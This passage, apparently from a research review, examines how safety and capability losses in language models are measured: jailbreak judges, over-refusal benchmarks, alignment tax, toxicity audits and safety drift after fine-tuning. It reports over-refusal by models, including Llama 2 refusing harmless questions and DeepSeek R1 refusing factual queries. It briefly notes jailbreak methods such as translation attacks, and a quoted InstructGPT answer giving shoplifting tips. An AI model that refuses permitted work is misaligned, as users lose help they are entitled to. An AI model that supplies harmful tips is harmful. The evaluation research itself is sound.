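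This grading matters because a successful attack often produces a useless answer. An earlier paper reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

### How far judges agree with people

Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers that four models gave to harmful requests. They then compared the scores from several automatic judges with the median human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1.

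| Judge | What it checks | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | Whether the answer contains a stock refusal phrase | +0.48 |
| GPT-4 Judge | How harmful the answer is | +0.21 |
| OpenAI moderation API | Whether the text triggers a content filter | −0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | Whether the answer carries out the behaviour | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | Refusal, detail and persuasiveness | +0.01 |

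A positive error means the judge's harm score is too high. String matching overstated harm and tended to rank the attacks in the opposite order to human raters, with a rank correlation of −0.39, compared with 0.85 for the StrongREJECT rubric. The content filter understated harm because it missed harmful answers written in neutral language.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two other sets of human labels. The judges that needed a general-purpose language model all used the same one, which lacked the usual safety training because a model with that training may refuse to grade harmful text. On 400 answers that included refusals, the HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels 88.3% of the time and StrongREJECT 89.5%. A newer judge called JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller questions, reached 92.3%, but the developers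 of JADES had created that dataset. JADES also came first on the second dataset, which other researchers had built.

Those percentages look reassuring, but judge errors matter most when a model is already fairly safe. If $a$ is the true ASR, the measured ASR is

$$\text{measured ASR} = (\text{hit rate}) \times a + (\text{false-alarm rate}) \times (1 - a)$$

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5.8% of harmless ones, which was JADES's false-alarm rate on the 400 answers. If a safety stage cuts the true ASR from 30% to 3%, the measured ASR falls from 31.1% to 8.3%, and about two-thirds of the remaining "successes" are judge errors. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower for a model that gives plain refusals, since these are easy to grade. Even so, a reported ASR of a few per cent may be mostly judge errors.

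People also disagree about what is harmful. For their Egida dataset, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had three people label each of 1,000 answers as safe, unsafe or uncertain. Llama-Guard-3-8B, the judge in their experiments, agreed with the raters 77.67% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 75.48% of the time. The first figure leaves out answers that raters marked as uncertain, so it does not show that the judge is better than a person. All five raters co-wrote the paper. The judge and the raters agreed more often about illegal weapons and cybercrime than about fake news, which suggests that the judge has trouble recognizing misinformation.

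### Why fine-tuned models are hard to compare

Task fine-tuning can also make safety harder to measure, because it can change how a model answers as well as whether it refuses. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets. One of these, ARC, consists of school science questions answered with a single letter. After training on ARC, some models also answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

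The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 86.4% to 91.0% on ARC, but the share of its answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Much of that rise is probably judge error. A judge that checks for useful harmful information would make the opposite error and rate a broken model as completely safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. High perplexity can indicate incoherent answers.

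Even when the answers are coherent, the conclusion can depend on the judge or the set of questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Over five passes through the data, the harmfulness rate fell according to Llama Guard but rose according to a judge that checks only for compliance. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics dataset, it was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful questions. This difference between question sets might help explain why *RefusalGuard* disagrees with Cao and colleagues about the effect of GSM8K on the same model.

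The settings used to generate answers can also affect the results. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. Fraser and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The Llama models complied more often on average at 0.7, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. At 0.7, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user for a racist request one time and fulfilled the same request another time.

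Fraser and colleagues also repeated each training run with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on the Dolly instruction set complied with 73% or 82% of harmful requests depending only on the seed. Results also varied more between repeated tests of a fine-tuned model than of the original. A safety stage that appears to cut harmful compliance by five points in a single run may therefore have had no effect.

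### Over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures needless refusals with 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The questions fall into ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, historical events and violence in video games. The test also includes 200 harmful counterparts. For example, one harmless question is about killing a Python process, meaning a running computer program, and a harmful one is about killing a person.

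Röttger and colleagues read every answer and distinguished full refusals from partial ones, in which a model objects to the question and then answers it anyway. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 38% or 59.6%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

XSTest soon became too easy for the best models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much larger test, made by having a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones on similar topics. Three other models then voted on whether each result was harmless. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts and 600 harmful ones. About 1,000 of the harmless prompts, each refused by at least three leading models, form a hard subset. The refusal rate on that subset is useful for comparing models, but it greatly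 overstates how often a model refuses ordinary requests.

The method of counting refusals also differs. Cui and colleagues searched answers for typical refusal phrases in the full set, but used GPT-4 for the hard and harmful sets. The two methods' results differed by only 2.4 percentage points for a version of GPT-3.5 and 1.2 for Llama-3-70b, so phrase matching seems to work better for counting refusals than for judging harm.

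Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts was 0.89. A lower attack success rate after a safety stage may therefore reflect a model that refuses more often in general. Only a test with both kinds of prompt can show whether the model has become better at telling them apart.

### MMLU by likelihood and by generated text

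MMLU has 14,042 test questions with four options each. Under likelihood scoring, the test program compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. Under generative scoring, the model writes an answer and a program looks for the chosen letter in the text.

The two methods can disagree after safety training. In this invented example, the question is about a poison and the correct answer is B.

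| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 0.02 |
| B | 0.09 |
| C | 0.03 |
| D | 0.01 |
| "I", as in "I can't help with that" | 0.80 |
| All others | 0.05 |

Likelihood scoring compares only the four letters, so B ranks highest and the model gets the point. In generative scoring, the model will probably refuse and get nothing. The first result correctly shows that the model still has the knowledge, and the second that a user would not get it. Likelihood scoring can therefore miss a safety tax caused by needless refusals or a broken answer format. Generative scoring includes these effects but can't separate them from lost knowledge unless somebody reads the answers.

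Some generative versions of MMLU score the model's text without checking for an answer letter. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used one that compares the text with the correct option by ROUGE, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. After their safety training, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored much lower on this test but only slightly lower on a suite of tests with fixed answers. ROUGE scores also drop when a model words a correct answer differently, so the loss partly reflects a change of style.

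### How large a loss a test can detect

A test contains only a sample of the questions that somebody could ask, so its score has a sampling error. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 65% on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35 / 14{,}042} = 0.0040$, or 0.4 points. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, has only 30 questions, so a score of 40% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 30} = 0.089$, or about 9 points. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the measured score, so the true AIME score could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 58%.

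A comparison of two scores involves two such errors. If they are independent, the scores must differ by more than about 2.8 standard errors for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The table applies this rule to some common tests, using assumed scores typical of small models.

| Test | Questions | Assumed score | Standard error (points) | Smallest clear difference (points) |
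|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 65% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 80% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 10% compliance | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| XSTest, harmless part | 250 | 10% refusals | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 35% | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 40% | 8.9 | 25 |

A developer can detect smaller losses by comparing the answers question by question, because both tests use the same questions and only the changed answers matter. If 10% of a model's MMLU answers change, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{0.1/14{,}042}$, or 0.27 points, and a loss of about half a point becomes detectable. On AIME, a model would still have to get at least six more questions wrong and no new ones right, a drop of 20 points, for the loss to be detectable.

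Averaging repeated attempts also reduces the noise in small tests. If a model had a 40% chance of solving each AIME question, its average score over 16 attempts at all 30 questions would have a standard error of only 2.2 points. This removes much of the randomness in generating answers, but the result still covers just 30 questions. None of these calculations include the variation between training runs, and measuring that requires several runs with different seeds.

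*EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, "no significant loss" on a small test may only mean that the test was too small to detect a loss.

### Scores near chance and near the ceiling

Random guessing on a four-option test scores about 25%. If a model answers a share $k$ of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses the rest, its expected score is $k + (1-k)/4$. A score of 65% then corresponds to a $k$ of 53%, and a score of 30% to a $k$ of under 7%. If a safety stage halved $k$, the 65% score would drop by 20 points and the 30% score by only 2.5.

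GPQA also has four options, so guessing scores about 25%, which makes it a weak test for small models. The unchanged GPQA score that Sun and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is therefore only weak evidence that safety training did no harm. If the model started at 35%, it could lose most of its real knowledge of the subject before its score fell by more than the 9.4 points in the table.

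When a model scores near the top of a benchmark, the questions are too easy to reveal much about changes in its ability. A model that solves 97% of grade-school math problems may get worse at long proofs and still score 97%. Some of its few misses may also come from wrong answer keys, and a change in ability wouldn't affect those.

The strongest models had reached about 90% on MMLU by the end of 2024, so it does little to separate today's leading systems. *EvalSafetyGap* also cites a 2026 analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, meaning the top models' scores had bunched together.

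Most experiments on safety stages use small open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. These models typically score between about 45% and 80% on MMLU, far enough from both ends of the scale that the benchmark can still reveal a loss of about one point in the knowledge it covers. However, MMLU involves little of the long reasoning that AIME requires.

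## Before-and-after figures from released models

Developers sometimes publish test scores from before and after alignment training, and independent researchers also test released models. These figures come from models that people use, some far larger than those in most experiments. However, two versions of a model usually differ in more than their safety training, so it is hard to tell what changed the scores.

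### InstructGPT's toxicity

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rank a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

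InstructGPT's training put helpfulness ahead of safety. In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model replies with a paragraph of tips. The figures for InstructGPT therefore show the effects of alignment training in general, with little or no refusal training.

Ouyang and colleagues tested toxicity with 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen to cover mild and very toxic prompts about equally. The models continued the prompts with no instruction, an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, or an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives the average Perspective scores of the 175-billion-parameter models (lower is less toxic).

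| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction about tone, InstructGPT and GPT-3 were about equally toxic. When both were instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT's average toxicity score was 16% lower than GPT-3's, and Ouyang and colleagues counted about 25% fewer toxic outputs. When both were instructed to be offensive, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The training seems to have made the model better at following instructions about tone, whether respectful or offensive.

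People who rated continuations of 1,729 prompts confirmed the first two results. They also rated a version with only SFT as the least toxic, but the worst at continuing the text. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this version wrote very short or broken answers, which would partly explain its low toxicity.

### InstructGPT's alignment tax and a partial remedy

RLHF also lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests, which Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. Their remedy was to keep training the model on its original pretraining text during reinforcement learning. This adds a third term to the standard objective:

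$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

Here $z$ is a passage of pretraining text, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight training puts on still predicting such text well. OpenAI set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning example, which doubled the training time.

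The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models on four tests. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage. SQuADv2 tests reading comprehension, and DROP's questions require counting or comparing facts in a text. In each cell, the first score is without worked examples in the prompt and the second is with them.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF only | RLHF with pretraining text |
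|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 78.1 / 79.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 / 69.8 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 / 35.3 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 / 39.9 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |

With worked examples, the pretraining text restored all the points lost on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of those lost on translation. On DROP without worked examples, it restored only 2 of the 14 points lost. A version with only SFT scored 15.8 on that test, so most of the decline probably occurred before reinforcement learning began.

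Ouyang and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of raising $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, to 100 times its usual value on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the model's reward was much lower. The scores probably did not recover because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts don't require. The same could happen in a safety stage that trains only on harmful requests, even if a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour on those requests.

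### Harmlessness training and model size

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's models to be harmless as well as helpful. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the models into helping with crimes or using toxic language, and marked the more harmful of two responses. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and on separate judgements of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

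The effect on capability depended on model size. Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests, including a version of MMLU. Small models lost accuracy after RLHF, and they call these losses "severe". Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before RLHF when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. This pattern suggests that RLHF mainly improved the larger models' ability to identify the task from the question alone, since worked examples give a model without RLHF the same information.

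OpenAI's much larger model lost accuracy on HellaSwag after RLHF alone, whereas Anthropic's larger models gained. This may be partly because OpenAI started with SFT, while Anthropic relied almost entirely on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's SFT-only model had already dropped from 78.1% to 75.3% on HellaSwag when tested without worked examples.

Bai and colleagues also took models fine-tuned on Python code and trained them with RLHF on ordinary conversation, which is the order a company would use to align a specialized model. The models' scores rose on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, presumably because they had got better at following instructions. This is evidence that alignment training can follow task fine-tuning without damaging the skill, although the RLHF also taught helpfulness, which would be expected to raise scores on any test written as an instruction.

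Bai and colleagues warn that studies of small models could give the wrong idea about large ones. They suggest that larger models lose less capability because they are less prone to catastrophic forgetting. Most experiments on safety stages use small models, so they may overstate the loss in the largest ones. But the threshold of about 13 billion parameters probably does not apply to current models, which have trained on far more text than Anthropic's models had in 2022.

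### Llama 2 and GPT-4

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's base models gave toxic continuations to between 21% and 26% of ToxiGen prompts, depending on model size, while the chat versions did so for at most 0.02%. The chat training included SFT and RLHF for both helpfulness and safety, so the drop reflects all of this training.

Meta also tested the effect of safety data more directly by training several versions of a model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, with increasing amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples. With more safety data, the model gave fewer very unsafe answers, while its average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Because only the amount of safety data changed, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of a base model with a chat model. However, safety data never made up more than about a tenth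 of the mixture, and the helpfulness score came from Meta's own reward model, which does not measure knowledge or reasoning the way MMLU does.

OpenAI compared the base GPT-4 model with the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams written for people. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the RLHF version. OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially changed the model's basic capability.

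The same report shows that GPT-4's confidence became a less reliable guide to its accuracy after RLHF, a loss that the exam average does not measure. Before RLHF, when the model gave an answer on part of MMLU a probability of 80%, it was right about 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.007 before RLHF to 0.074 afterwards. A model can therefore keep its accuracy while its confidence becomes a worse guide to which answers are likely to be wrong.

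### Reports from 2024 and 2025

A developer can isolate the effect of safety data by retraining a model without it. For *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the Allen Institute for AI removed the safety examples from its SFT mixture. The resulting model did much worse on safety tests, but most of its other skills stayed roughly the same. This suggests that safety data does little harm to other skills when it is mixed with a large amount of general data. The experiment did not test a separate final round of safety training.

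DeepSeek's report on R1 gives a rare estimate of how much safety training in the final stage lowered a large reasoning model's accuracy. The released model answered 63.7% of Chinese SimpleQA, a set of 3,000 short factual questions, correctly. DeepSeek says it would have scored over 70% without reinforcement learning for safety, and that the score fell mainly because the model refused to answer some of the questions.

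With 3,000 questions, the standard error of the score is about 0.9 points, so a gap of more than six points is unlikely to be due to chance. DeepSeek also rewarded reasoning and helpfulness in that stage, but this did not prevent the loss. Needless refusals of factual questions would hardly affect mathematics and coding scores, so developers should look at other scores too.

NVIDIA reported a smaller improvement in safety when it published its safety recipe in July 2025. After SFT and reinforcement learning, an open model's content safety score rose from 88% to 94%, and its product security score from 56% to 63%. NVIDIA says there was no measurable loss of accuracy. The training used answers from the target model or a closely related one.

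The content safety figure combines two tests, one of which uses NVIDIA's own data and safety classifier to judge the answers. If the score is the share of safe answers, the recipe cut the share of unsafe ones from 12% to 6%. The security figure comes from garak, a program that runs many kinds of attack on a model. A score of 63% means that the model did better than average on 63% of these attack tests, not that it resisted 63% of attacks.

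The claim about accuracy is harder to assess because NVIDIA's announcement does not name the model or the accuracy tests and gives no accuracy scores. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the tests were large enough to detect a small loss.

### An audit of toxicity in 28 open models

Independent audits avoid some of these problems because the same people test every model in the same way. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested 28 small models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi families. They compared four base models, six instruction-tuned versions released by the developers, six versions they fine-tuned themselves, and 12 popular versions by outside developers on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

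Hawkins and colleagues had each model continue 2,400 prompts. They drew 1,000 at random from RealToxicityPrompts and chose another 1,000 from the same collection that had high severe-toxicity scores. The last 400 came from a different dataset and concerned race, gender, age or religion. The models generated at most 50 tokens per prompt, always taking the most probable next token. A RoBERTa classifier then scored each output from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as toxic. The classifier was trained to detect hate speech and can miss other insults.

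Hawkins and colleagues made their own versions by training the instruction-tuned models with LoRA for a single pass through Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 instructions and answers that contains no intentionally toxic material. The table gives the resulting toxicity rates. Microsoft had not released base versions of the two Phi models.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
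| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Instruction tuning reduced toxicity in all four models that had a base version, and fine-tuning on Dolly then reversed most or all of the improvement in three of them. For Gemma-2-2B, the number of toxic outputs fell from about 158 to 14 and then rose to 144. Using a Bayesian analysis of the underlying scores, Hawkins and colleagues found credible differences in every comparison in the table except the change in Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on Dolly.

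The overall rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because over 40% of the prompts were severely toxic. On the 1,000 random prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 2.1% before instruction tuning, 1.0% after it and 2.8% after fine-tuning on Dolly. Llama-2-7B's chat version (2.8%) did no better on these prompts than its base model (2.2%). Its overall improvement came mainly from the severely toxic prompts, where the rate fell from 15.2% to 7.8%.

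Meta had reported almost no toxic output from the same chat model on ToxiGen, compared with 6.3% in this audit. The two tests used different prompts and classifiers, so the figures do not contradict each other, but they show that a model with a toxicity rate near zero on one test can have a higher rate on another.

Results for individual topics are less reliable because each topic had only 100 prompts. For instance, Llama-2-7B's toxicity rate on prompts about gender rose from 7% to 15% after instruction tuning, a difference of eight outputs that could be due to chance.

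### Why harmless data made models more toxic

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two explanations for Dolly's effect. Fine-tuning may make a model forget its earlier safety training, in which case its toxicity rate should move back towards its base model's. Alternatively, the model may learn new habits from Dolly, in which case different models should end up with similar rates.

Their figures fit the second explanation slightly better. The instruction-tuned models' rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3%, but after fine-tuning on Dolly all six were between 5.8% and 8.8%. Among the four with a base version, Llama-2-7B went from the highest rate as a base model to the lowest after Dolly, and Gemma-2B went from the lowest to the highest. If the models had simply returned to their earlier behaviour, their order should have stayed roughly the same. Four models are too few to settle the question, and both processes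 could contribute.

If fine-tuning mostly brings back old toxic behavior, a developer could repeat the original safety training in much the same form as a final stage. If the fine-tuning data teaches new toxic behavior, the safety data may need to resemble the task data, so that the model learns to avoid toxic language in the style it has just acquired.

The 12 versions by outside developers show that toxicity is hard to predict from a model's purpose. A version of Phi-3-mini tuned by an Italian company had a toxicity rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.5% for the original. The rate rose less, from 1.1% to 2.4%, in a customer-support version of Gemma-2B. On the severely toxic prompts, a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned for German was less toxic than the original, and one tuned for Chinese was more toxic.

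Two models designed to refuse less also gave different results. An "uncensored" version of Llama-2-7B had a toxicity rate of 10.0%, up from 6.3%. A version of Gemma-2-2B whose developer had tried to remove its refusals had a rate of 0.8%, barely above the original's 0.6%. If the removal worked, Gemma's low toxicity did not depend on refusing to continue offensive text. This is further evidence that toxicity and refusal can change separately.

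None of the 12 models had a safety evaluation on its Hugging Face page. A user who relied on Google's or Meta's toxicity figures for the original model would have had no warning of the change.

### Models adapted for medicine and law

Later audits have looked at whether models for specialized work comply with harmful requests. The largest, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (2026), covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal versions and models that the researchers adapted themselves. Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, but the same model frequently improved on one safety test and got worse on another.

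Nakao and Takemoto's *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts and found similarly mixed results. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or pushing a patient out of bed. GPT-5.4 judged whether the model's words and planned actions violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

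On average, the violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower for the medical models than for their general counterparts, but this difference was not statistically significant. The average is close to zero because it combines changes in both directions. Seven of the 14 medical models were safer than their counterparts. The UltraMedical models were safer, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion.

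Tests with medical questions and ordinary harmful requests give less favourable results. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares models on high-risk medical queries, and *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests models in Japanese conversations that become harmful over several turns. Researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 patient-doctor conversations for *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing lost safety.

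| General model and medical version | Measure | General | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and UltraMedical | Unsafe responses (lower is safer) | 1.6 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Medical-Finetuned | Unsafe responses (lower is safer) | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a medical SFT version | Unsafe responses (lower is safer) | 20.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-8B and II-Medical-8B | Safety score (higher is safer) | 5.60 | 4.50 |
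| Qwen3-32B and II-Medical-32B-Preview | Safety score (higher is safer) | 6.40 | 4.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and a clinical assistant | HarmBench refusals (higher is safer) | 87.0% | 57.5% |

The first two rows show that the label "medical fine-tuning" is a poor guide to a model's safety. Both medical versions are related to the same Llama model, but one gave far more unsafe responses and the other only slightly more. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* attributes the difference partly to the training objective, not only to the medical data. The larger Qwen3 model lost more than the smaller one, so these results give no sign that size protects a model.

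UltraMedical was safer than its counterparts in Nakao and Takemoto's robot test but much less safe on medical queries. The starting points may explain the contradiction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave almost no unsafe responses to the medical queries, so its score could hardly improve. In the robot test, every Llama model had a violation rate above 60%, which left plenty of room for improvement. Refusals learned in ordinary conversations evidently carried over poorly to robot commands, so fine-tuning had less safe behavior to remove.

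A capability test may not reveal such a loss. In *SafeTune*, the clinical assistant's refusal rate on HarmBench fell by almost 30 points, while its score on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, slipped only from 52.5% to 50.6%. The training made the model sound like a helpful clinician without improving its exam score, so a developer who checked only medical accuracy would have seen little change.

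### Customer service and personal data

Fine-tuning for customer service can also weaken refusals, although it seems a less risky use than medicine. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* (ICLR 2026), Choudhari and Singh trained chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of real messages about bookings. They made three versions of the dataset: one with personal data removed, one with it left in, and one with it left in and the speakers' roles swapped. They then tested the models with harmful requests from SORRY-Bench.

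The models' strong refusals fell from an average of 42.6% of requests before this training to single digits afterwards. Safety fell most in the models trained on personal data, and more than 10% of their answers were harmful and also contained personal information. They also revealed such information when answering unrelated philosophical questions. Swapping the roles reduced these leaks but did not reliably restore refusals.

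Choudhari and Singh recommend thoroughly removing personal data for safety as well as to meet legal requirements. Their experiment supports this, because the versions with and without the data otherwise used the same messages. But refusals still dropped sharply when the data was removed, so a company would still need to restore them. A later safety stage might do that without stopping leaks of personal data, since a model can reveal a customer's details when answering a harmless question it has no reason to refuse.

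### Other differences between versions

Most of these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of a final safety stage. A chat model differs from its base model by all the training done in between, and a gain from one part of that training can hide a loss from another. The improvements that Bai and colleagues reported in larger models could hide such a loss, as could GPT-4's unchanged exam average.

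OpenAI's comparison of o3, which was trained to refuse, with GPT-5, which was trained to give safe answers where possible, has the same weakness because the models' general training also differs. Comparisons of medical models with general-purpose ones can mislead for another reason. If the two models were fine-tuned separately from the same base model, the medical model may never have had the safety training it appears to have lost.

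Unlike the developers' reports, most of the audits measure how much safety a model loses in task fine-tuning. This is why a company might want a final safety stage, but the audits do not show whether such a stage would restore the lost safety or how much it would reduce capability. NVIDIA's recipe and DeepSeek's estimate for R1 come closer to showing this, but NVIDIA gives no capability scores and DeepSeek reports the loss of capability on only one test.

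Developers also choose which results to publish. A company has a reason to report a safety gain and little reason to look for a test on which its model got worse. Reports of losses therefore deserve more trust than reports of no loss, especially when no scores are given to support a claim of no loss. OpenAI's results for InstructGPT and DeepSeek's for Chinese SimpleQA are valuable partly because they were unfavourable to the companies that published them.

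A released model usually comes from a single training run. Fraser and colleagues found large differences between runs and argue that a reliable estimate of a fine-tuned model's safety requires several rounds of training the model, generating answers and judging them. An outside auditor can repeat the last two steps but usually not the training. The developer can repeat all three, and could also train otherwise identical versions with and without the safety stage and test both on the same prompts.

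## Training experiments on toxicity

Researchers who train a model themselves can isolate the effect of that training on toxicity. Their experiments show that SFT and DPO can each make a model's language less toxic. The reduction tends to be large with training data chosen to address toxic language and small with general chat data. It is harder to tell how much the training reduces general capability, because most of these experiments measure that with perplexity, which is a poor guide to what a model knows.

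### General chat data

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained several versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. One version saw only C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The others saw the same pages plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They then tested SFT on general instruction and code data, and DPO on a general set of preference pairs. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

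| Pretraining data | Further training | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | SFT | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | SFT | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| 10% from 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

With clean pretraining data, general SFT and DPO lowered toxicity by only about 1.5 to 3 points. DPO had a much larger effect on the model whose pretraining data included 4chan, which ended up far less toxic than the clean model after the same training. Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs a clear internal representation of toxicity before training can suppress it. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxic text from a model's internal states about one percentage point more accurately if the model was pretrained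 on data that included 4chan.

A company that adds a safety stage to a finished model can't change the pretraining data, but the result shows that the same method can work very differently on two models. These models were trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used for Olmo 3, so the pattern may not hold for larger models.

### Data aimed at toxic language

Training on pairs of toxic and harmless text with DPO reduces toxicity more than SFT for safety does. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on four base models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, using 2,000 training pairs. The average toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.44 before training, 0.40 after SFT and 0.31 after DPO. DPO beat SFT on all four models, perhaps because it also trains on the text to avoid. Both methods were baselines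 for the paper's own technique, so better settings might have improved either of them.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training to write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. A toxicity classifier chose the least toxic reply as the preferred answer and the most toxic as the rejected one. DPO on 7,000 of these pairs cut the toxicity rate from 23% to 11%. Two other versions of the experiment ranked the replies with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal states. These lowered the rate to 14% or 15%.

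Each version was trained once and tested on only 100 comments, so the drop to 15% could be due to chance. The drop to 11% is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the same classifier was used to select the training pairs and score the results, which may exaggerate the improvement.

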